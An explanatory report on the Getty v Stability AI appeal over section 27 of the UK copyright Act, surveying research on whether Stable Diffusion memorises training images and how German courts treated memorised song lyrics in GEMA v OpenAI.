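Popple and Acton list Getty's grounds with the paragraphs of the trial judgment that each one attacks.

| Trial judgment | What the judge did | Getty's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Paras 596 and 601 | Used the meaning of "copy" in section 17 to interpret "infringing copy" | Section 27 has its own clear definition |
| Paras 597 and 601 | Held that the article must be a copy | Section 27 contains no such requirement |
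| Para 600 | Treated copying during development as irrelevant to the finished model | She ignored development and looked only at the final version |
| Para 601 | Held that section 27 does not cover a process that involves infringement but produces something that is not an infringing copy | The argument is circular and contrary to the wording |
| Para 601 | Held that "making" means producing the record of the information | It means making the weights themselves |
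| Paras 596 and 598 | Relied on the pensions case and on *Sony v Ball* | She misapplied both |
| Para 602 | Rejected Getty's argument from policy | She did not take the purpose of the Act into account |

Most of these attack, in different ways, the holding that an infringing copy must be a copy. But Getty also has to overturn the judge's view of "making". If making the weights means only recording the finished numbers, the weights would fail the test in section 27(3) even if it did not require a copy.

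Getty is right that the sentence it calls circular proves nothing by itself. The court was deciding what counts as an infringing copy, so it does not help to say that the section excludes articles that are not infringing copies. But the sentence makes sense as a summary, because the judge had concluded four paragraphs earlier, for separate reasons she gave, that an infringing copy must be a copy.

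Stability replied on appeal that extending liability in this way is a matter for Parliament. That is a good answer to Getty's policy argument, because a court cannot widen a statute merely to achieve a better result. It is a weaker answer to Getty's argument from the wording, which is that Parliament has already covered the weights by making liability depend on how someone made an article. If section 27 means that, the court would be applying the statute as it stands.

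The BPI, the trade body for British record companies, intervened in the appeal, which allows it to make arguments to the court without being a party to the case. It cites German cases about AI models, including on whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. Those cases are of limited direct use to Getty, because Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion contains no copies of its photographs.

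Stability could also defend its victory by arguing that the judge was wrong about "article". Popple and Acton note that it could do this without a separate appeal, by filing a respondent's notice, in which the winning side gives additional reasons for upholding the result. Popple and Acton thought the Court of Appeal might well agree with Stability, especially if it was willing to consult the parliamentary debates that the trial judge had refused to read. It is unclear whether Stability raised the point.

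### "Making" and the cake

Carpmaels & Ransford, a firm of patent and trade mark attorneys, has published the most detailed criticism of the trial ruling, *Getty v Stability AI* (2026). The firm accepts that the judge's conclusion seems logical if "infringing copy" has its ordinary meaning. But it thinks she probably misread section 27(3), under which an imported article is "also" an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

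Carpmaels & Ransford read "also" as introducing an equal and alternative definition of "infringing copy". On this reading, whether an imported article is an infringing copy depends on how it was made, even if it never contained a copy.

The word "also" need not mean that much, because it is the natural way to join subsection (3), on imports, to subsection (2), on articles made in Britain. The idea of making is the same in both subsections, and linking them does not widen either one.

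The firm's argument about "making" is stronger. The firm says that making a cake includes choosing, buying and mixing the ingredients, not just taking the sponge out of the oven. In the same way, making a model should include training it, with the photographs as the ingredients. The photographs no longer exist in the finished weights, but the weights could not have taken their present form without training.

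This is closer to ordinary English than the judge's distinction between creating information and recording it. But the Court of Appeal could accept this criticism and still dismiss the appeal, because Getty would also have to show that making the model "would have constituted" an infringement, not merely have involved one.

Other parts of the Act support the narrower reading. Under section 17, copying includes "the making of copies" that are transient and, for an artistic work, making a three-dimensional copy of a two-dimensional one. Both provisions use "making" to refer to making a copy. If section 27 uses the word in the same way, making an article infringes copyright when the article itself reproduces the work.

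Section 24(1) also supports the narrower reading of section 27. It makes a person liable for making, importing or dealing in an article "specifically designed or adapted for making copies" of a particular work, if they know or have reason to believe that it will be used to make infringing copies. A printing plate or a mould could be such an article. Parliament could therefore control articles connected with copying without calling them infringing copies, and it limited that liability to articles with a specific purpose. Getty could reply that section 24(1) concerns how an article will be used, so it need not limit section 27, which concerns how the article was made. That reply is reasonable, but Getty must still show that the words of section 27 support its broader rule.

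### Did the definition replace the word "copy"?

Getty also says that the judge should have applied the definition in section 27 without adding a requirement taken from the phrase it defines. The general point is a good one. If a tax statute provides that a person is "resident" in a country if they spend 183 days there in a year, Parliament has replaced the ordinary meaning of "resident" with a count of days. A court should not then also require the person to have a home there merely because the ordinary meaning suggests one.

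Section 27(1) requires "infringing copy" to be interpreted in accordance with the rest of the section. Getty can argue that Parliament did the same here as in the tax example, so a court should ask only whether someone imported the article and whether making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

The judge relied on the pensions case for her answer, but the ordinary meaning of a defined phrase was only one part of the argument in that case. This part of her reasoning is therefore vulnerable, and Getty would have a good chance of overturning it if she had given no other reasons.

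The judge's conclusion could stand without relying on the word "copy". If section 27 used an invented phrase such as "restricted article" instead of "infringing copy", a court would still have to decide when making an article constitutes an infringement of copyright. For Stable Diffusion, the dispute would be about whether copying photographs during training was enough to make the production of the weights an infringement. Getty would therefore still face the same difficulty with the word "constituted".

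Getty's best route is therefore to persuade the court that making the weights and copying the photographs were a single activity. The facts support this, because the training required copying the photographs. Stability's best answer is that a single activity can produce several things, which the law can treat differently. Here, the training run produced both stored copies of the photographs and weights that were not copies.

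The wording can support either reading, and Popple and Acton think the outcome is hard to predict. They describe the Court of Appeal as currently quite friendly to owners of intellectual property and willing to make major decisions. The structure of the Act favours Stability, particularly because section 17 links infringement by copying to making copies.

### How far Getty's reading could extend

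Popple and Acton also warn that a Getty win could make many third parties liable. If an infringing copy does not have to be a copy, someone with the necessary knowledge might infringe copyright by dealing in any article whose production involved an infringing work at any stage.

A change to the cake example shows the problem. Suppose a bakery in Calais makes lemon cakes for a supermarket in Kent. For every batch, the bakers print several pages of detailed instructions from a British cookbook and tape them above the work surface. The text is protected by copyright, and each printout is an unlicensed copy. The cakes contain none of the text. The cookbook's publisher tells the supermarket about the copying, but the supermarket keeps selling the cakes.

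On a broad version of Getty's reading, the cake is an article and the supermarket has imported it. Printing the instructions in Kent would have infringed copyright. If the printing counts as part of making the cake, the cake is an infringing copy of the cookbook, and the supermarket is liable for selling it because it knows the facts. On the judge's reading, only the printouts are infringing copies.

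Getty would presumably want to avoid this result. It could argue that printing the instructions is preparation and not part of making the cake. But Getty needs a broad meaning of "making" that includes storing photographs before and during training. Carpmaels & Ransford's cake analogy even counts buying the ingredients as part of making the cake, so it would be difficult to exclude printing the instructions.

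It could also say that the copyright work must affect the finished article, as the photographs affected the weights. But the recipe determines what the cake contains and how the bakers make it, and it probably influences the cake more than any single photograph influenced Stable Diffusion.

A better limit would require that making the article necessarily involves copying the work. The bakers could have bought the cookbook and read the instructions from the page, but nobody can train a network on a digital photograph without copying it. That limit would exclude the cake and still include the model. But section 27 does not contain this condition, so a court that adopted it would be adding words to the definition, which is what Getty accuses the trial judge of doing.

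The knowledge requirement would protect some sellers, since a supermarket with no reason to suspect the bakery would not be liable. But a letter from the publisher could give the supermarket the necessary knowledge, and it would then have to stop selling an ordinary cake or risk a claim. This is a strong reason for the Court of Appeal to be cautious, although the court could avoid the problem by adopting a narrower rule and explaining which words of the Act support that rule.

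### Copying abroad and selling in Britain

Several critics are more concerned about the ruling's effects than about the statute's wording. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can train their models outside the UK, beyond the reach of UK copyright law. Carpmaels & Ransford say the ruling exposes a gap, because section 27(3) seems meant to stop people from infringing abroad and importing the results. The law firm Mills & Reeve says the ruling could discourage companies from training models in the UK, contrary to the government's ambition to make the country a global centre for AI.

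The university's conclusion is a little too broad. UK law can still apply to a foreign-trained model if its weights contain a copy of a protected work, or if someone in Britain uses the model to reproduce one. But the criticism is persuasive for a model like the one in this case, whose weights hold no copy of the claimant's work. If two companies train the same model on the same photographs without permission, one in Manchester and the other in Oregon, only the Manchester company risks a claim in Britain for copying the photographs during training, yet both can supply the finished weights to British customers.

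The best answer is that this difference arises because copyright is territorial, and section 27(3) is only a limited exception to that. On this view, the section covers imported copies, not everything that benefits from copying abroad. For example, a British publisher can sell a history book whose author made and used unlicensed photocopies in a foreign library, and the book is not an infringing copy of the photocopied material.

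Getty's interpretation would also close only part of the gap, because it would not cover services hosted abroad. Parliament could regulate both downloads and hosted services, while the Court of Appeal can only interpret rules about importing and dealing in articles. This somewhat supports Stability's argument that Parliament should decide, but does not settle what section 27 means.

### If Getty loses

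If the Court of Appeal agrees that an infringing copy must be a copy, its ruling will bind the High Court in later cases. Getty's claim will be over unless the Supreme Court agrees to hear a further appeal. Other copyright owners can still sue over imported weights, but they will have to prove that the weights contain or once contained a copy of a particular work.

The court could also accept Getty's argument about the word "copy" but keep the judge's narrow meaning of "making". Getty would still lose, but for a different reason. Later claimants would then argue more about which stage of production counts as making an article, and less about what the article contains.

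Popple and Acton observe that the Court of Appeal could reach the same result for a different reason, by ruling that an "article" must be physical. Getty would still lose, but the rules on importing and dealing would no longer apply to any downloaded file, including a pirated e-book or model weights that contained a memorised photograph. The photographer would have to use the rules on primary infringement and argue that each download in Britain made a new copy of the photograph.

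### If Getty wins

Slaughter and May point out that if Getty persuaded the court that an "infringing copy" need not be a copy, the court would still have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright. That hypothetical question is close to the one raised by the training claim that Getty abandoned.

The court might answer it briefly, since both sides accepted that training involved storing the photographs. Even a brief answer could influence later claims against companies that do train in the UK. It would not settle all of them, because a developer might have a defence that Stability did not, such as the Act's exception for computational analysis of works in non-commercial research.

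If Getty also won on that question, the trial judge's findings would make Stability liable for the versions it had offered for download, but only in relation to photographs for which Getty could prove its rights. CMS says the consequences could include damages and an injunction against distributing the model in the UK. An injunction over v2.x would have little practical effect on Stability, which has already retired those versions. Getty would gain more from the precedent, and it would probably ask the court to reconsider the order that Getty pay most of Stability's costs.

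A Getty win could affect other companies immediately. Fairhurst says it could bar UK businesses from possessing, selling, hiring out, advertising or distributing language models trained without authorisation or another lawful excuse. But to be held liable, a business would have to know, or have reason to believe, that its copy of the weights was infringing, and somebody with rights in the training material would have to sue. The risk would fall on businesses that had downloaded an open model, not on those that only use a model hosted abroad.

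A judgment for Getty would give copyright owners more power to demand licences from developers who publish their model weights. Those developers could instead block downloads from Britain or offer only a hosted service, in which case British users would lose access to the weights and copyright owners might still receive nothing.

A Getty win would also not settle whether a model contains its training data. Mills & Reeve expected the appeal to cover whether the judge was right that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of Getty's works, but Slaughter and May thought Getty probably could not raise this point because it had not argued it at trial.

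Getty's legal argument makes the question unnecessary anyway, so the Court of Appeal could decide for Getty without considering what the weights retain.

The model's contents would still matter in other cases. Suppose a university trains a model under the exception for non-commercial research, and the model memorises a photograph. Getty's argument about unlawful training would fail because the exception allowed the copying. If a company then sold the weights in Britain, the photographer might argue that the weights were a copy and that the exception did not permit their sale. The photographer would have to prove that the model had retained the photograph, and the court would have to decide whether this amounts to copying.

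## Has Stable Diffusion memorised any of its training images?

Researchers have recovered training images from early versions of Stable Diffusion, so those versions memorised some of them. The first large experiment appeared in January 2023, the month Getty issued its claim. Neither that experiment nor the main studies since looked specifically for Getty's photographs, and Getty did not argue at trial that the weights contained any. A claimant making that argument would have to build on this research, but most of it concerns v1.4, which Stability was not responsible for releasing.

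### About a hundred pictures from 175 million attempts

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image generators can leak their training data. The experts in the Getty trial called it "the Carlini study", after Nicholas Carlini, another of its lead authors.

The team tested v1.4. Trying every caption in the training data would have taken too much computation, so they started with the pictures they thought the model was most likely to have memorised. Software turned each training picture into a list of 512 numbers describing its content, and the team counted pictures with very similar lists as near-duplicates. They took the captions of the 350,000 pictures with the most near-duplicates and generated 500 new pictures from each caption, 175 million in all.

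They then looked for signs of copying among the new pictures. Each picture starts from different random noise, so 500 pictures from one caption should differ from one another. If at least ten were nearly identical, the team treated them as a likely copy and compared them with the training picture. For two pictures $a$ and $b$, each with $d$ colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, they measured the distance as

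$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and the team accepted anything up to 0.15 as a match. For comparison, saving a picture as a heavily compressed JPEG changes it by about 0.02. All the copies shown in the paper are within 0.05 of their originals.

The team found 94 training images this way. They also checked the thousand highest-ranked pictures by eye, which brought the total to 109 according to the paper, although its figures add up to 107. In the best-known example, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a slightly grainy version of a training photograph of the American evangelist of that name. Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the recovered images, and most of the others were products, logos and posters. About 35% had an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use.

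The team recovered an image from roughly one caption in 3,200, but this rate does not show how much of its training data the model memorised. They chose the captions most likely to work, so the rate for ordinary photographs should be much lower. On the other hand, they counted only near-identical versions of whole pictures, and a model may retain images that these prompts failed to bring out.

The same team tried the captions of the 10,000 most unusual pictures in the training data and recovered none of them. The trial experts said that outliers are at greater risk of being memorised, but they were describing outliers that the model had also been trained on many times. The experiment suggests that being unusual is not enough by itself. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) concludes that typical examples are more at risk.

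### Copies of part of a picture

A generated picture can also copy only part of a training image. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) looked for such copying in v1.4, and counted a picture as a replica if it contained an object, in the foreground or background, that was identical to one in a training image apart from minor changes.

Researchers took 9,000 captions at random from a set of 12 million LAION pictures, used Stable Diffusion to generate a picture from each, and searched the set for its closest match with copy-detection software. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5. The researchers saw a significant amount of copying in that group, but did not say that all 170 were copies. They searched less than 0.6% of the training data, so they probably missed other copies.

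This rate is far higher than one in 3,200, even though Somepalli and colleagues did not pick out captions with many duplicates. It is higher mainly because they used a much looser definition of copying, under which a picture could count because of a single piece of furniture.

None of the 9,000 pictures matched the image whose caption was used as the prompt, but some phrases produced parts of other images. Prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced the same sofa about 20% of the time, presumably because sellers had photographed many different prints above it. An internal Stability chat from March 2023 mentions "watermarks and furniture…20% of the time", but the High Court did not explain in its judgment whether this was the same problem (para 607).

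In one of the paper's examples, the caption credited a photographer for Getty Images and described a guest at the 2015 Vanity Fair Oscar party. The closest training image came from the 2017 party, and the model had reused only the background. Many photographers probably took pictures in front of that background, so the match does not show that the model had retained a Getty photograph.

A claimant may not need to find a copy of a whole picture, because copying a substantial part of a work can infringe copyright. But the copied part must be a substantial part of the claimant's own photograph. That would be hard to show if the part is a sofa or a backdrop that also appears in other people's pictures.

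### Duplicates and the change from v1 to v2

The loss formula helps to explain why duplicates matter. Training reduces the average error over every entry in the dataset. If picture $i$ has $k_i$ of the $N$ entries, and $L_i$ is the average error on that picture, then

$$L=\sum_i \frac{k_i}{N}\,L_i$$

A picture with 1,000 entries therefore counts a thousand times as much in training as a picture with one, and reproducing it exactly reduces the network's overall error more. The effect comes from some pictures having more entries than others. Somepalli and colleagues point out that if every picture had 1,000 entries, the same amount of training should produce the same model as if each had one.

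Their figures support this explanation. A random picture in their LAION sample appeared 11.6 times on average, while the pictures the model had copied closely appeared 34.1 times. Most of the images Nasr and colleagues recovered had at least 100 copies, though they had searched only for pictures with many duplicates. The trial experts cited a range of 200 to 3,000 copies from that study (para 145).

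But Stable Diffusion never reproduces many heavily duplicated pictures. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) found that the pictures v1 reproduced exactly were more likely than other heavily duplicated ones to have the same caption each time. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) found that copying was common in models trained with captions, while models trained without them often did not copy at all. If a picture always has the same caption, the network can learn the caption as a label for it. A news photograph that hundreds of websites publish under different captions may therefore be harder to recover than its number of copies suggests.

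The LAION data contained many duplicates. Webster reports that almost a third of the two billion English-language pictures are near-duplicates, and about 500 million are duplicate files. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023) describes a practical way to remove them. CompVis did not remove duplicates for v1, but the developers of v2 did, using a perceptual hash. This is a short fingerprint of a picture that changes little if someone resizes or recompresses it.

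Webster compared the two versions using a cheaper test. With some captions, v1 produced a clear copy after a single noise-removal step, when it would normally have only a blur. This made it possible to screen the captions of the two million most duplicated pictures by running the network once for each. Webster then checked the most promising ones and found the following numbers of copies:

| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact copies | Template copies | Exact copies of a picture with another caption |
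|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | No | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | Yes | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| Realistic Vision, adapted from v1 | No | 90 | 32 | 15 |

A template copy matches a training picture except in one area that varied in the training data. For example, a shop might use the same photograph of a room many times and change only the colour of the carpet. These versions can have different perceptual hashes, so removing duplicates leaves most of them in the dataset. This probably also explains why v2 still drew Getty's watermarks, since the photographs under the watermark were all different.

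The table suggests that removing duplicates prevented most exact copying, but v1 and v2 also differed in other ways, so it does not prove this. Webster writes that v2 produced no exact copies, although the table lists four. Webster also seems to have chosen the captions for v2 from those that had looked promising on v1. If so, the search could have missed pictures that only v2 had memorised.

Nasr and colleagues ran a more controlled test on small models. They removed 5,275 near-duplicates from a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures and trained a new model on the rest. They recovered 986 training images from it, compared with 1,280 from the original model. They expected removing duplicates to reduce memorisation more with a dataset as large as Stable Diffusion's, and Webster's later figures are consistent with that.

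Newer research has focused on separating real memorisation from chance resemblance. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) compared the pictures a model produces from suspect captions with those from 300 control captions. Of 61 suspect images, the test confirmed that Stable Diffusion v1.4 had memorised 36 and v1.5 had memorised 35, and 32 of these were the same images. A cruder comparison would have given 47 and 49. On a strict pixel-by-pixel measure, v1.4 copied only five of the images and v1.5 copied ten.

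The same paper tested a later release of Realistic Vision and confirmed 30 memorised images, 29 of which v1.4 had also memorised. Someone who adapts Stable Diffusion and publishes the result can therefore pass on images the original model memorised.

### When a model starts to memorise

Since 2025 several groups have studied when memorisation begins during training. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained small diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, each 32 pixels square. They counted a generated face as memorised if its closest training photograph was less than a third as far from it as the second closest.

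Their main model produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs it was trained on. It started to copy them later, after a number of steps that grew in proportion to the size of the dataset:

$$\tau_{\text{mem}}\approx 300\,n$$

Here $\tau_{\text{mem}}$ is the number of training steps before copying starts, and $n$ is the number of photographs. With 2,000 photographs, copying would start after about 600,000 steps, and with 20,000 it would start after about six million. A developer who stops training before copying starts gets a model that can produce new faces without copying the training photographs. If the dataset is large enough for the size of the network, the model never memorises the photographs, however long training lasts.

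Bonnaire and colleagues stress that repetition alone does not explain the delay. In one test they used every photograph in every training step, so after the same number of steps each model had been trained on each of its photographs equally often. The models trained on more photographs still took longer to memorise them.

This is consistent with the evidence about duplicates in Stable Diffusion. Bonnaire and colleagues gave every photograph equal weight, whereas duplication gives some pictures in LAION hundreds of times more weight than others. Their way of counting copies would also miss a copy of a duplicated photograph, because its two closest matches in the training data would be equally close.

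The results suggest that a photograph with one entry in LAION was at little risk of being memorised. With 512 pictures in each step, the formula implies that the small models were trained on each face about 150,000 times before they began to copy. CompVis went through its high-resolution pictures only two or three times when training v1.1. The number 300 applies to one small network and cannot be transferred to Stable Diffusion, but the difference between 150,000 times and two or three is very large. The failure to recover any of the 10,000 unusual pictures is also consistent with a low risk.

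*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found the same proportional delay. In one experiment, two models trained on entirely different sets of 2,048 faces at first produced similar pictures, then diverged as each began to memorise its own set. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) suggests that with most practical datasets, memorisation would take longer than any reasonable training budget allows. This conjecture is about the dataset as a whole and does not rule out copying of a few heavily duplicated pictures.

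How much a model memorises also depends on its size. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) found that larger models could memorise more pictures before they began to generalise. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, the largest network memorised more than 95% of its training data within 4,000 passes, while the smallest had memorised barely 10% after 100,000. Nasr and colleagues had already seen signs of this in Imagen, a Google model with two billion weights. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images they tried, and three unusual pictures that appeared only once in its training data.

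The risk of memorisation is also higher when someone downloads Stable Diffusion and trains it further on a small collection of images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* reports that Stable Diffusion began to overfit when trained further on part of LAION. A company that adapts the model to a few hundred photographs could therefore cause it to memorise them, even if the original version had not.

*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) tries to predict how much a model will memorise by measuring how much a generated picture reveals about the model or training dataset it came from. When models generalise well, a picture reveals very little, because models trained on different data would produce much the same range of pictures. The measure could help developers reduce the overall risk of memorisation, but a photographer could not use it to find out whether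 a model had retained a particular picture.

### Is a memorised photograph in the weights?

The experiments show that Stable Diffusion can produce near-copies of some training images. People still disagree about whether such a copy is already in the weights or is created only when someone enters a prompt. Nasr and colleagues took no position, noting that technical and legal experts were still debating whether a model that memorises pictures "contains" them.

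Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model's weights contain a copy of any work the model has memorised. They count a work as memorised if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. In their view, memorisation happens during training, and the output only reveals it. US copyright law defines copies as objects from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". A drive holding a low-resolution version of a film fits that definition, and they say a model does too for any work it has memorised. They do not say that every such copy infringes copyright.

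OpenAI took a different view when the *New York Times* sued it over articles that its models had reproduced. It suggested that the newspaper had manipulated the models with unusual prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen defended OpenAI by comparing the case to suing a toothpick manufacturer. He argued that someone who measured a toothpick precisely enough and converted the measurement into letters could find any newspaper article in it. On this view, the user makes the copy, using the model as a general tool.

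The toothpick comparison fails for the clearest examples of memorisation. Someone looking for an article in a toothpick must already know the article to choose the right measurement. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" contains no information about her pose, clothes or background, so those details must come from the weights.

Cooper and Grimmelmann quote Carlini as saying that there is no other explanation. But in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), Carlini worries that lawyers on both sides rely on the extraction experiments, which he designed to study privacy and security. Showing where a picture's details come from does not settle what counts as a copy in law.

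The view that copying happens only when someone prompts the model is more convincing for pictures the model has not memorised. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, England. An image generator could draw this although its training data contained no such picture. The result might still infringe copyright in the character, but any infringing copy may exist only once the model has produced the image.

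In an intermediate case, Nasr and colleagues gave small models half of a picture and asked them to fill in the rest. The models did this much better if they had been trained on the picture. Some of the missing half therefore came from the weights, but the user had supplied the half the model was shown. A claimant relying on such a test would have to separate what the model had retained from what the prompt contained.

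A British court would start with section 17(2) of the CDPA, under which copying includes "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument does not transfer directly, because the US definition depends on what people can get out of an object, whereas the British wording depends on whether someone has reproduced or stored the work.

The words "any medium" should cause little difficulty, because the High Court judge read them broadly. The dispute would be about what storing "the work" means.

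In ordinary language, storing something electronically means keeping it in a form from which a computer can recover it. Weights that reliably produce the Lotz photograph when prompted with her name store it in that sense. Stability argued in the Getty case that the weights could not be a copy because they did not store "the visual information" in Getty's photographs (para 592). That argument also helps a claimant here, because a near-identical output from a short prompt is evidence that the weights do store the visual information in the photograph it reproduces.

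A person can copy a work without meaning to, so it is a weak argument for a developer to say that nobody intended to keep the photograph. The developer has a better argument if the photograph appears only rarely. Nasr and colleagues investigated a caption if ten of the 500 pictures generated from it (2%) were nearly identical. A damaged disc that plays one time in fifty still has the song on it, and a model may likewise have stored a photograph that it rarely reproduces. But if a near-copy appears once in a million attempts, and only with a very detailed prompt, it is hard to say that the model stored the photograph rather than happened to draw something similar.

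The storage argument fits section 17(2) better for a photograph that the model repeatedly reproduces from a short prompt. The weights could then be an infringing copy of that photograph, even on the High Court's reading of section 27. But if the court decided that the copy came into existence only when the model ran, importing the weights would not bring a copy into Britain, and the claimant would have to sue over the output.

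### What a claimant would have to prove

A claimant would need evidence for each photograph and each version of the model. Apart from ownership and the developer's knowledge, there are four things to prove:

1. **The photograph was in the training data for that version.** Stability did not contest this for 17 Getty works and v1.4, v2.x, XL and v1.6 (para 604). Other claimants could look for their pictures in LAION's public list, but later filtering may have removed them.
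2. **The model can produce the photograph, or a substantial part of it.** The claimant should record every prompt and every attempt, including the failures, so that the court can see how often it happens.
3. **The details came from the weights.** Stable Diffusion can also start from a picture that the user supplies, so the test should use short text prompts and different random noise. Control captions would help to show that the resemblance was not a coincidence.
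4. **The model copied the claimant's photograph.** Two photographers at the same event may take almost the same picture, and a shared background proves little.

On the High Court's reading, proving that a photograph was used in training would not show that the model is an infringing copy. Training can leave a detectable trace in the weights without storing enough of the photograph to rebuild it. Nasr and colleagues could identify 71% of the pictures used to train some small models, while wrongly identifying only 1% of the others, but they recovered far fewer of the pictures themselves.

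A model may have memorised a photograph even if a test fails to recover it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that any data a valid test extracts must have been memorised, but the test may miss other memorised data. In court this uncertainty hurts the claimant, who has to prove that the model contains a copy.

Copyright owners have some advantages over the researchers. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods needed help such as captions, suitable prompts or access to the training data. Getty already has its photographs and captions. Using Webster's method, it could screen the captions of all 12.3 million Getty items in the LAION subset by running the network once per caption. That is much less work than generating 175 million complete pictures, though Getty would then have to examine the promising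 results one by one.

The strongest published evidence of memorisation would be of limited use against Stability, because it concerns v1.4, which CompVis released. People who distribute v1.4 or models adapted from it could still be at risk of liability.

Webster found some copying in v2.0 even after duplicates were removed, but most of the examples were template copies and none has been linked to Getty. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) tested v2.1 alongside v1.4, using known pairs of pictures and captions from Webster's work. Evidence about one version can suggest which photographs to try on another, but a claimant would still have to recover the photograph from the version the defendant supplied.

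None of these experiments tested XL, so a claimant would need almost entirely new evidence of memorisation. By the time of XL, Stability was removing pictures with Getty's watermarks from the training data. That would have excluded many previews copied from Getty's own websites, but not the unwatermarked copies that newspapers and other customers had licensed and published, which are also the copies most likely to appear many times.

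## How have German, EU and US authorities treated copies inside a model?

The High Court did not have to decide whether weights that have memorised a work contain a copy of it. On 11 November 2025, a week after the High Court's judgment, the Munich Regional Court held that they do, in a case about song lyrics and ChatGPT. The same chamber reached the same conclusion about a music generator in July 2026. In the United States, a federal judge has let a group of artists argue that Stable Diffusion itself contains their pictures, and the US Copyright Office thinks the answer depends on what a model has memorised.

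### Nine songs in ChatGPT

GEMA, which collects royalties in Germany for songwriters and music publishers, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* identifies the models at issue as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. GEMA's evidence was that ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to "simple user queries" (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025), such as a request for the words of a named song.

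OpenAI's defence resembled Stability's. The company said its models did not store particular training data, and that their parameters (weights) reflected what they had learned from the whole dataset. It also said users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the prompts.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it gives each possible next token a probability. If the correct tokens of a verse have probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, and the software picks each token at random according to those probabilities, the chance of getting the whole verse is

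$$P=p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n$$

Suppose the verse has 100 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, the verse will practically never appear. At 99% it appears about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. If the software always picks the most likely token instead, it produces the verse every time at both 99% and 99.9%. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities for the memorised lyrics were often close to 100%.

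The court held that the memorised lyrics were reproduced inside the models. According to CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed there only as probability values spread over many parameters, because the models could still output them in recognisable form. The court also held that the outputs were a further infringement and that OpenAI was responsible for them.

The EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", whether direct or indirect, temporary or permanent. Those words support the Munich court's view that a copy doesn't have to be a separate file. Section 17 of the CDPA is similarly broad, so the wording of the two laws does little to explain why GEMA won and Getty lost.

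### Why the mining exception did not help OpenAI

OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which the EU's 2019 copyright directive defines as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Article 4 of the directive allows copying of lawfully accessible works for this purpose, unless the copyright owner has opted out. People may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.

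Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied the exception to copies made while assembling the training data, but not to the lyrics the models had memorised. According to Mondaq's account of the reasoning, memorisation serves no ongoing mining function and leaves a reproduction in the trained model.

In 2024, a Hamburg court ruled for LAION, the non-profit behind Stable Diffusion's training list, after a photographer sued it for downloading a picture while compiling its dataset. The Munich court distinguished that decision because it was about assembling a dataset, and accepted that the exception can cover that stage.

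Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much training the Munich ruling allows. Meese reads it as excluding the training process itself from the exception. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) argues that the ruling confirms that developers can rely on the exception, provided training does not lead to memorisation. Open Future's reading fits the court's reasons better, because the court objected to what remained in the model after the analysis. But under that reading, developers may not know until after training whether the exception applied.

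The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that copyright owners had consented by putting their works online. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, to provide information, and to pay damages. GEMA lost only its claim that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters' reputations by attributing altered lyrics to them.

### Was the evidence good enough?

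The Munich judges inferred from the model's output that it contained a copy of the lyrics. Freshfields criticises this as a shortcut. In its account, the judges reasoned that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, that prompts could extract at least some of them, and that this could not be a coincidence.

The first part of the inference is sound, because a request that gives only a song's title does not supply its words. If the model returns long passages exactly, their wording must come from the weights. Freshfields' objection is stronger against the last step, which treats information in the weights as a "reproduction" in copyright law. That is a question of law that a closer technical analysis of ChatGPT would not have answered, though the analysis might have shown how reliably the model produced each song and how much prompting this took.

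Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* questions the reliability of the evidence, arguing that the court accepted curated screenshots as proof, gave decisive weight to seemingly simple prompts, and drew conclusions about training in general from examples produced by GPT-4o.

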